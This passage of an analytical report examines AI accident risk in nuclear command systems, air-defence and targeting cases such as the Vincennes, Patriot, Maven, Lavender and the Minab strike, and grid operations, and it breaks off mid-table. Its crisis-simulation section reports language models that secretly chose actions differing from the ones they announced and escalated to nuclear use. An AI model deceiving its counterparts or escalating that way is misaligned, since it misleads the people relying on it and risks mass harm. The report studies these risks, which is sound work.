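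Scott Sagan, whose study of American near misses supported Perrow's normal accident theory, argues that officers might have launched the bombers if one of these alarms had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis. Such a coincidence is plausible, because the Soviet exercise of March 1980 caused a threat assessment conference by itself. Reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see an American alert and respond with one of their own. A US defence official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

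The other reading of these false alarms is that layered checks worked every time. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was nowhere near starting a nuclear war, because people recognized that the data were false and prevented any irreversible step. Starting a bomber's engines is easy to reverse, and sending it to attack would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. Their conclusion doesn't contradict the GAO, since an international crisis can stop well short of war.

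The second reading is right about the outcomes, but it gives too much credit to human judgement in general. People followed procedures that made the June alarm worse, and Podvig concludes from that alarm that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. Three more specific protections were mainly responsible for keeping the false alarms from escalating. Officers could see sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment, the first responses were reversible, and the Soviet Union planned to wait for explosions before retaliating. SAC made poor use of the direct sensor data until after June 1980, when it told duty officers to check NORAD's warnings against that data, under most conditions, before alerting the bombers.

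Governments can also weaken such protections. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has mentioned nuclear use in response to reliable data on a missile launch, which would not require waiting for an explosion. Podvig thinks the underlying procedures have probably changed little, but outsiders cannot check whether Soviet practice in 1983 is still a good guide to Russian risk today.

The false alarms support the claim that errors in a few positions could cause enormous harm, but they are much weaker evidence about how likely that harm was.

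### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each alarm as serious as these five had a chance $q$ of ending in nuclear use. The chance that all five would end safely is $(1-q)^5$, which is 95% if $q$ is 1%, 59% if it is 10%, and 33% if it is 20%. At 95% confidence, five safe outcomes rule out only values of $q$ above about 45%, so the system could have been very safe or very dangerous.

Even a long record without an accidental nuclear war is compatible with a substantial risk of one. No false alarm has caused a nuclear war in the 66 years since the Thule incident. If the risk had been constant, this record would rule out an annual chance above about 4%. But at 1% a year, there would have been about an even chance of no such war in those 66 years, and there would be a 63% chance of at least one in a century.

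The risk changed over time. Engineers fixed particular faults, but GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring. The Soviet Union and the United States also made some of the same mistakes. In January 1978, a Soviet radar commander showed a visiting official a simulated attack from China without telling headquarters, and the alarm reached the General Staff. Officers cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In 1979, a NORAD simulation appeared on NORAD's live displays.

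Historians also see only part of the record. An American false alarm on 28 May 1980, which lasted a few seconds, was unknown to the public for decades, and the Soviet record is fragmentary. The record is also biased, because no one could study these alarms if one of them had led to a war that destroyed the records and killed the historians.

The senators' counts are more informative if an assessor takes the stages one at a time. In 18 months, 147 display conferences about possible threats led to four threat assessment conferences, so roughly one alarm in 37 went further, which is a fairly solid estimate for the first stage. None of the four led to a missile attack conference, but with only four cases, the chance that the next one would could still be as high as about 50%. The record provides the least evidence about the final stages, where a mistake could have started a war.

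## Where AI sits in nuclear command systems today

The Cold War false alarms came from radars, satellites, a stray simulation and a faulty chip, and people had minutes to judge each one. AI could now affect several steps between the sensor and that judgement. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the sensors, people and links a government uses to detect an attack and direct its nuclear forces. Its work has roughly five steps. Sensing detects a possible launch, and warning assessment is the judgement of whether the signals amount to an attack. Decision support gives leaders information and options. Planning matches weapons to targets, and transmission sends an authenticated order to the forces.

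In the table, "stated" means that a government has announced a policy or intention, "reported" means that researchers, journalists or industry have described a use, and "inferred" means that analysts are reasoning from what a country does elsewhere.

| Step | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Reported: rule-based software identifies launches | Inferred from the automatic Soviet system of 1983 | Reported: research on radar recognition. Inferred: use in missile warning |
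| Warning assessment | Reported: AI combines data from over 300 sensors | Little public information | Inferred |
| Decision support | Stated: AI will speed up human decisions | Little public information | Reported: purchases by the army. Inferred: nuclear use |
| Planning | Reported: AI in general military planning. Inferred: nuclear planning | Little public information | Inferred |
| Transmission | Stated: AI should not weaken safeguards. Reported: AI in NC3 cybersecurity | Reported: an automated backup, not known to use modern AI | Little public information |

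### The evidence behind the table

The evidence is firmest for the United States. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, write that missile-warning systems use rule-based AI to identify a launch and calculate its path, then pass the result to people for validation. Such software is decades old, and many engineers would call it automation rather than AI, so whether nuclear warning already uses AI depends partly on the definition.

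The Pathfinder system matters more for accident risk because it sits between the sensors and the people who interpret their data. It combines military, commercial and government sensor data, previously kept in separate systems, into a single picture for NORAD. Mishra and Reiner say this lets operators assess threats faster. Public accounts don't show how much NORAD would rely on Pathfinder to confirm a missile attack.

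General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". He also spoke of bridging the gap toward adopting AI in nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of the adoption was still to come. Mishra and Reiner see growing momentum toward adoption, because the Pentagon's 2018 statement of nuclear policy, the Nuclear Posture Review, did not mention AI directly.

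Paul Scharre and Michael Depp judge in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear operations are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for now. The department is still working on AI for uses such as NC3 cybersecurity, but it is concentrating on general planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that AI reaches the most consequential tasks late. The focus on intelligence analysis is less reassuring, because an analyst's report can influence a nuclear crisis without passing through any NC3 system. The chatbot that misidentified a Chinese ship's cargo was a tool for this kind of analysis.

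In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) had to rely mainly on technical, media and industry reports for China. A state aerospace company began work in 2015 on recognising targets with deep learning and combining data from several radars. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly used AI to predict the course of hypersonic missiles. Neither example shows that an operational warning centre uses the results. Some of the evidence is easy to misread as nuclear. A 2020 Chinese military contract for an AI "early warning" platform concerned cyberattacks, and the army's purchase of a machine-learning platform for decision making had no stated nuclear purpose.

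Russia has disclosed much less. Its best-known automated system, Perimeter, dates from the 1980s. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes it as a backup that could send launch orders to the missiles after an attack had killed the leadership, with a small crew in a bunker making the final decision. Russian officers have since said it is still in service. Perimeter shows that a state may automate part of ordering a launch when it fears losing its leaders, but it isn't evidence that Russia uses machine learning for this.

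### What promises of human control cover

Suppose an AI filter wrongly classifies a satellite signal as a missile attack. The duty officer passes on the warning, a second AI system summarises the options, and the president orders a launch. The government has kept a promise of human control over launch, because a person made the decision, but that person acted on a machine's error. Philip Reiner told the *New York Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now shape all the information a leader uses to decide whether to launch. Automation bias makes the problem worse, because people tend to trust automated output too readily.

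The US commitment covers more than launch. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review requires a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Informing" plausibly includes warning assessment, but the policy doesn't specify which actions are critical or whether a person who sees only the AI's summary counts as being in the loop. The Trump administration published no new review in 2025. Saalman notes that it had not explicitly overturned the old policy, and Cotton repeated the wording in March of that year.

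The United States, Britain and France made a joint commitment in similar terms in a 2022 paper for the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It too covers both informing and executing decisions, and it has the same gaps. Russia and China did not join it.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never explicitly agreed to this with the United States before, and Scharre and Depp call it a valuable first step. The statement is narrower than the American policy because it mentions only the decision. Rose Gottemoeller, a former US arms control official, told senators a year later that diplomats still had to work out what the statement meant, according to Lokmat Times' *US Senate sounds alarm on China's nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025). China's arms control white paper of November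 2025 returned to vaguer language about human control of "relevant weapon systems".

No official talks on AI in nuclear decisions had followed the 2024 statement when Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions that use AI, according to Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine*. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保？* reports that the three leaders did not discuss nuclear uses of AI. Bessent's account is therefore weak evidence of a new nuclear commitment, and keeping people "involved" could mean giving them only a minor role.

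American legislation has also focused on the later steps. A 2023 bill would have barred federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The defence act for 2025 contains a weaker policy statement that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards" (Hays 2026, *On the Precipice*). The statement names weapon functions, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the positive human actions needed to carry out a president's decision, but not warning assessment.

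In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. It urged nuclear-armed states to declare that these systems would stay under human control and would not initiate a decision to use nuclear weapons on their own. More than 110 states voted for it, but the United States and Russia voted against it, and it is not binding. The United States already has a policy of human control, so a vote against the resolution does not necessarily mean opposition to the principle. The outcome still leaves each nuclear-armed state to define "human control" and judge its own compliance.

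None of these commitments includes inspection. A government could promise that officers will always have access to raw sensor data, and even show foreign visitors how the officers get it, but outsiders would still struggle to confirm what software runs in a secret command centre.

### Two sensors and one AI layer

The main technical protection against a false warning is to require that two kinds of sensor, such as a heat-sensing satellite and a radar, confirm it. American officers call this dual phenomenology because the sensors detect different physical phenomena.

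It works only if the two sensors err independently. Let $p$ be the chance that each sensor gives a false alarm on a given day, and let $\beta$ be the share of each sensor's false alarms that come from a cause affecting both. The chance that both give a false alarm on the same day is

$$P = \beta p + (1-\beta)^2 p^2$$

If two sensors each err one day in 1,000 and only 1% of those errors share a cause, the sensors will falsely agree about eleven times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

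| Share of errors with a common cause | Both sensors wrong on the same day | Compared with independent sensors |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 1,000,000 days (about 2,700 years) | 1 |
| 1% | Once in 91,000 days (about 250 years) | 11 times as often |
| 10% | Once in 9,900 days (about 27 years) | 101 times as often |

These numbers are invented. With a 1% overlap, about nine in ten false agreements come from the shared cause.

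The simplest way an AI layer could create an overlap is for one model to take in both data streams and produce a single assessment. A mistake in the model would then look like agreement between the sensors. Two separate models could also make the same mistake if developers trained them on the same simulated attacks, which is hard to avoid because nobody has data from a real one. Or a satellite alarm might prompt the radar's software to lower its threshold and look for a missile in a particular place, which would make a false match more likely.

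AI could still make the whole system safer if it reduced each sensor's errors enough. In the example, it would need to cut them about tenfold to offset a 1% overlap, and about a hundredfold to offset a 10% overlap. A developer who reports only that AI has halved false alarms hasn't shown that false confirmations are any rarer. An operator could limit the danger by giving officers each sensor's readings directly, bypassing the AI, much as officers had direct sensor feeds in June 1980.

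### The 2026 crisis simulations

Several studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see whether they escalate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. In each game, the models led two nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

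On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender, through diplomacy and conventional war, to full strategic nuclear war. Nuclear-level actions had a 5–15% chance of an accident, in which the simulation replaced the chosen action with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

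The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight in scenarios with a deadline. Its typical peak of escalation also rose with a deadline, from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. Full nuclear war occurred three times, always in a deadline scenario. Gemini chose it once. Payne attributes the other two cases to accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 past the severe options it had chosen, although he writes in some of the paper's footnotes that the model chose full war itself.

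The rules explain some of this aggression. In each turn the side with the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding tended to lose territory and brought no obvious reward. The instructions also described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the story. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate precise rates, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

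The 95% is therefore not the chance that an AI adviser would recommend nuclear use. The models were playing leaders in a game, and Payne writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. The study also had no human players for comparison, though Payne cites earlier work in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis.

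The differences between the models are better evidence. They behaved very differently under the same rules, and one of them also changed its behavior greatly when there was a deadline. A command that tested an AI adviser only in slow, open-ended exercises could misjudge how it would perform in a nuclear alert, which always has a deadline. Replacing one model with another could also change the advice, even if the system's formal authority stayed the same.

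### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

The case for using AI in NC3 is strongest for detection. Better pattern recognition could distinguish a research rocket from a missile more reliably than older software. Mishra and Reiner also describe tools that spot failing equipment before it breaks down. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argued that better reconnaissance can give leaders more credible information where nuclear powers distrust each other. Another Chinese academic argued in 2022 that AI could reduce misjudgements by making early warning more reliable.

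AI could also give people more time. Suppose missiles will arrive in 15 minutes and officers need 6 to assess the warning, which leaves the president 9. If AI cuts the assessment to 2 minutes, the president has 13. The extra 4 minutes could be used to check another sensor or call the other side's leader. But they reduce risk only if the military uses them this way, and a commander may prefer to act sooner. An adversary can't easily tell which the commander intends.

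### Danger without a malfunction

Some Chinese military researchers distrust US intentions for AI in nuclear weapons. In November 2026 the *New York Times* reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies of AI and nuclear weapons. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could cut the US nuclear decision process from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026). Other researchers fear that AI will help the United States find and destroy China's missiles before China can retaliate.

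China has about 620 warheads, while the United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800 and hold many more in reserve. China depends on enough of its weapons surviving a first strike, and has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that China worries that the United States could strike any weapon as soon as it moves or leaves its hiding place.

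The fear may be exaggerated. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the investigation doesn't show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones, and includes no official statement from Beijing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese experts tend to overestimate American military AI, and compared this to Cold War fears of a "missile gap". Two Chinese military institutes have also warned of a separate risk, that AI could amplify false information.

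But a mistaken fear can still change how a country prepares for war. Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* describes a choice between launching on warning and risking the loss of the whole arsenal. Launching on warning means firing after sensors report an attack but before any warhead explodes. Marshall Billingslea, a former US arms control envoy, told the Senate in December 2025 that China was moving to this posture. China's white paper mentions early warning and rapid response but also repeats the promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

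If China adopts launch on warning, a false alarm in its warning system would become more dangerous, even if false alarms were no more frequent. China would lose the protection that the Soviet plan to absorb a first strike gave in 1983. The risk would rise even if the American AI worked perfectly or was far less capable than Chinese researchers believe. An inventory of AI in American NC3 would miss this danger, because the AI that worries China may be in ordinary surveillance and strike systems, and the false alarm would happen in China.

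## Air defence and AI-assisted targeting

Conventional forces use automation in combat far more often than nuclear commands do, and investigators have examined some of the resulting mistakes in detail. Two of the best-documented cases come from air defence, where a crew may have only minutes to decide whether an approaching aircraft is a threat. In both cases, a computer had classified or measured an aircraft and people had to interpret the result, though neither case involved modern machine learning.

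### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and combines sensor data on its displays. Aegis recorded its data, so the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) could compare what the system had measured with what the crew believed.

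| | What Aegis recorded | What key members of the crew believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to about 13,500 feet | Descending rapidly towards the ship |
| Identification signal | The code that the airport's control tower had assigned | A code the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Turning off the airway to attack |
| Type of aircraft | Aegis could not identify types | F-14 |

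The F-14 code appeared once, early in the flight, and did not come from the airliner. An operator had aimed the identification equipment at the Bandar Abbas airfield, which military aircraft also used, and the equipment did not follow the airliner unless someone adjusted it by hand. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground.

Later, another operator began reporting that the plane was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested that under stress he had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening rejects data that do not fit. The captain's main air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the console in front of him. The captain was also fighting a gun battle with Iranian small boats, and had less than a minute to make his final decision.

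Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had performed as designed and that its sensor data were accurate. People made the decisive errors, but the design made them easier to make. The large screens the captain relied on could not show altitude in real time, so he depended on what others told him. Crowe recommended adding a display showing whether a contact was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary expected changes to the displays.

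Crowe doubted that the false altitude reports changed the outcome, because the aircraft had left a partly military airfield, was heading for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last report that the plane was descending may have been pivotal. Both men were judging their own forces, and the investigators had no access to the Iranian flight recorder. But the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* pointed out that the inquiry contradicted Crowe's first public account, in which the plane was diving outside its air corridor.

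The crew trusted an agitated colleague over the computer, which was accurate. This mistake was the reverse of automation bias, and a rule that people must always be able to overrule the computer would not have saved the airliner.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot ground-based air-defence system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and probably stopped every one. It also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three crew members. The US Army identifies the aircraft as a US Navy F/A-18 and a British Tornado. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, Patriot had classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars.

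Patriot's computers classify whatever the radar is tracking and, as MIT Technology Review explains, show operators their conclusions as icons on a screen. An operator who sees a missile icon may have little sense of how doubtful that classification is. In automatic mode, the system fires at a target it has classified as a threat unless somebody stops it, whereas in semi-automatic mode an operator has to order the shot. The Board describes the protocol in Iraq as largely automatic and adds that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

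Two other failures made a misclassification more likely to be fatal. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded signals performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries also had poor communication links with other radars and sometimes with their own headquarters, so crews often had nobody who could help them check a target's identity.

A very low error rate can still produce a high share of wrong shots, as the Board's figures show. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But Patriot had only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, so two of its 11 engagements, or 18%, were against allies. The US Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and reports that an Army general found it unacceptable. Real nuclear attacks are also rare, so most nuclear alarms are false.

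Patriot crews had seen the system display incoming missiles that did not exist and label friendly aircraft as missiles, according to *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004) by Robert Riggs, a television reporter who accompanied a battery. The crews may have been poorly prepared to question these tracks. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers' skill at following all the aircraft around them had "atrophied" because 12 years of training had focused on ballistic missiles.

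The machine was much more at fault here than in the Vincennes shootdown, because its software made the wrong classifications and its identification equipment failed. Nobody can quantify its share of the blame, since the Board found that the data were often too poor to establish exact causes. People also chose a protocol suited to heavy missile attacks, even though allied sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

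The Board recommended giving operators more control. That takes time, which a battery under heavy attack may not have, and failing to fire can also be deadly. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The radar never detected it, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), so more operator control would not have helped.

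### From data to attack

In a planned strike, the attacker chooses the target and often has time to check it. The table shows where armed forces reportedly use machine learning in such strikes. Most of the examples come from the Maven Smart System, a platform that the software company Palantir built for the US military.

| Step | What happens | Reported use of machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted communications supply data | Image recognition finds and labels objects |
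| Nomination | Analysts or software propose a target | Maven classifies targets, and a language model ranks them |
| Review | Staff check the target's identity, the age of the intelligence, nearby civilians and the law | The language model drafts legal justifications |
| Approval | A commander accepts or rejects the target | None reported |
| Attack | A unit fires at the target | Maven suggests the unit, weapon and plan in advance |

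Some of this account comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who described in March 2026 how, during the war with Iran, Maven combined data into one picture of the battlefield, matched units to targets and generated plans, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The claims about ranking and legal drafting come from press reports, including Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), which identifies the language model as Anthropic's Claude.

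A system used this way is advisory on the scales of authority described earlier. Its influence depends mainly on the review step, because a cruise missile given the coordinates of the wrong building will hit it.

### Maven's growth

Project Maven began in 2017 to detect and track objects in drone and satellite images. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year Maven contract with Palantir worth up to $480 million, initially for five major commands. A year later it raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). By March 2026 every US regional command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven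 a permanent programme with its own budget line by the end of September.

Maven looks like the rapid adoption in consequential tasks that Narayanan and Kapoor had not seen by 2025, although they excluded military AI. Emelia Probasco, a Georgetown University researcher and former naval officer, told DefenseScoop that Maven had grown so fast because it had very little structure around it, and that formal training was lacking. Optimists rely on slow procurement as one safeguard, but in this case it seems to have come after the system was in use.

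Further growth could change what Maven is allowed to do as well as how widely it is used. A former senior defence official distinguished between a platform that shows commanders the situation and one they use to direct forces. The official said that, as a permanent programme, Maven could "in theory" move from proposing targets for people to review to running the targeting itself. The Pentagon declined to say whether Maven would become the centre of its command network.

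### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. The officers described Lavender, a machine-learning system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. They said it had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war, and that the army relied on it heavily after a sample check found it was right about 90% of the time. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

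The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person was a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers are right, around 3,700 people were wrongly on the list, and the human check could hardly have removed them. In the military's account, Lavender had much less influence on targeting. The officers had first-hand knowledge but are anonymous, and the military was responding to an accusation against itself. Both accounts could be partly true, because rules can require an independent examination that officers under pressure reduce to a few seconds.

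### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. It killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182, KEYT reported.

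Public evidence shows much of the error. The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images showed that a wall had separated the school from the compound by 2016, and Reuters found that the school had its own website. Anyone who looked carefully at recent images would have had good reason to doubt that the site was still military.

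Officials have said little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that AI helped staff process information while people made the final decisions on what to attack. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was ongoing, while unnamed sources told reporters that the department planned to hold back the report until after the November elections.

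The fuller account comes from anonymous officials who described the unpublished investigation to Bloomberg. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The order for an overwhelming opening attack left less time to finalise targets, and the military had cut its civilian-protection staff. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command personnel also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

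On this account, the inquiry identifies over-reliance on AI as one of several causes, but it does not show that an AI system chose the school. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed the people who had supplied the old data, which is compatible with the later reports. Some people kept an outdated record, and others apparently assumed that the software would catch the error. That assumption leads to the errors of omission described earlier.

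Mistaken strikes also predate this use of AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, compares the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians. These earlier strikes are a good reason to examine how the military checks targets in general, but they don't rule out that AI weakens those checks.

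### What volume does to the checks

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 2% of nominated targets are wrong. At 50 nominations a day that is one error a day, and at 1,000 it is 20. If the number of reviewers stays the same, the number of errors that get through review rises faster than the total. In the table, ten reviewers work eight hours each, and a full check takes an hour and catches 80% of errors.

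| | 50 nominations a day | 1,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong nominations | 1 | 20 |
| Review time available for each | 96 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| Nominations that get a full check | All 50 | 80 |
| Wrong nominations that pass review | 0.2 | About 19 |

When there are 20 times as many nominations, more than 90 times as many errors get past review. Developers would have to cut the software's error rate from 2% to about 0.02% to offset this. The alternatives are to hire 20 times as many reviewers or to nominate no more targets than the existing reviewers can check.

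American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. Planners had probably prepared many of these targets well in advance, so the figure doesn't mean that staff had only minutes to review each one. It also doesn't show how many of the targets Maven had proposed. Military Times refers to hundreds of coordinates, while The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* puts the number of suggested targets at roughly 1,000.

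The errors in the table are independent, but real errors may share a cause. If a database has not been updated for years, its records could be wrong in the same way for every former military site that has become a school or clinic. A faster system would then work through the bad records sooner, perhaps before the first mistake led anyone to stop it.

### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

AI could plausibly have helped in both the Vincennes and Minab cases. Software that compared the crew's spoken reports with the radar data could have warned the captain that the airliner was climbing. At Minab, a program that compared each target's record with recent images might have found the playground and the new walls. It could check every target on a list each night without fatigue. After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed,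 according to an unnamed source in Bloomberg's report.

There is little evidence that AI already does this. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer software may well do better, but Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, said in 2026 that automatic targeting still captured less than half of targets because they were camouflaged.

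Patriot is better evidence that automation can save lives, since none of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged killed any coalition troops. This supports automatic defence against ballistic missiles, which are easier to define than a militant or a military building, but it is little evidence about choosing targets on the ground. To show that AI-assisted strikes are safer, a military would need to publish civilian deaths per strike, with and without AI, for similar targets. It would also need to publish total civilian deaths, because a system that halves the deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes still kills more civilians.

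### Is this catastrophic accident risk?

The direct harm from the Flight 655 and Minab accidents was local. Whether they count as catastrophic depends on the death threshold an assessor set in advance. Both would pass a threshold of 100 but fall far short of 10,000. Errors of this kind mostly add up with use, so breadth of adoption matters here too, but the relevant measure is how many commands use AI and how many targets they nominate, not how many firms in the economy have adopted it.

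A much larger loss would probably require a mistaken strike to draw in another major power. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that none of the databases used to check targets had the embassy's correct location. The bombing caused a serious diplomatic crisis but no war. In 2026 American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after a chatbot misidentified its cargo, and boarding it could have caused another crisis.

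This risk depends on both how many errors happen and where they happen. Suppose a command uses AI heavily in a regional war and makes about 1,900 wrong strikes in 100 days, as in the high-volume example above. If one in 1,000 hits a major power's forces or citizens, and one in 100 of those hits leads to a large war, the chance of such a war is about 2%. Suppose a second command makes only 20 wrong strikes but faces a major power directly, so one in ten hits that power. If each of those hits is as likely to escalate as in the first case, the chance of a large war is also about 2%.

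## Machine learning in electric grid operations

A failure in an electric grid can spread through the equipment without anyone deciding to escalate it, unlike a mistaken air strike, which becomes a wider war only if governments choose to escalate. When a power line disconnects, the electricity it carried shifts almost at once to other lines, and some of those may then disconnect too.

Grid operators must also keep supply equal to demand from moment to moment, because the grid itself stores almost no energy. If generation falls short, every generator slows down and the frequency drops below its normal 50 hertz in Europe or 60 in North America. A large enough drop makes protective equipment disconnect generators, which deepens the shortage. Operators therefore keep power stations and batteries in reserve, ready to produce more within seconds or minutes. As a last resort, they cut off some customers,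 which is called load shedding.

Much of this work happens in a small number of transmission control centres. The United States has about 140, including backups, which process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*).

### Surviving the loss of any one element

Operators try to run the grid so that losing any one line, transformer or generator would not cause further failures. Engineers call this the N-1 rule.

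A grid can be unsafe even when every line is within its limit, because if one line fails, the others must carry its power. Suppose three equal lines carry 300 MW into a city, and each can safely carry 140 MW. Each line carries 100 MW, but if one fails, the other two must carry 150 MW each. Overloaded lines heat up and sag, and may touch a tree. Relays, which disconnect equipment when they measure a dangerous current or voltage, may also shut the lines off. If a second line fails, the last one must carry all 300 MW.

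For $n$ equal lines that can each carry $R$, the most they can carry securely is

$$F_{\max} = (n-1)R$$

The limit here is 280 MW. If the operator had planned for a forecast of 275 MW, losing one line would have left 137.5 MW on each of the others, and the plan would have passed the test. But actual demand is about 9% higher than that forecast, so the grid would still have failed after losing the line. Any underestimate of more than 5 MW, or just under 2%, would have led to the same failure.

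Besides forecasts, control rooms use software that estimates the state of the grid from live measurements every few minutes and simulates the loss of one element after another. This software should detect that 300 MW is too much, but by then it may be too late to start a slow power station or to cancel maintenance on a fourth line. ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) that one such calculation takes so much computing time that it has to restrict its real-time studies.

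A better forecast makes the grid safer if the operator keeps the same margin, but the operator may use it to run the lines closer to their limit. In the table, the operator accepts about a 1% chance that the actual flow will exceed 280 MW. The typical error is the standard deviation of the forecast's errors, which follow a normal distribution.

| Typical error | Highest flow the operator plans for | Chance of exceeding 280 MW if a storm raises the typical error to 16 MW |
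|---|---|---|
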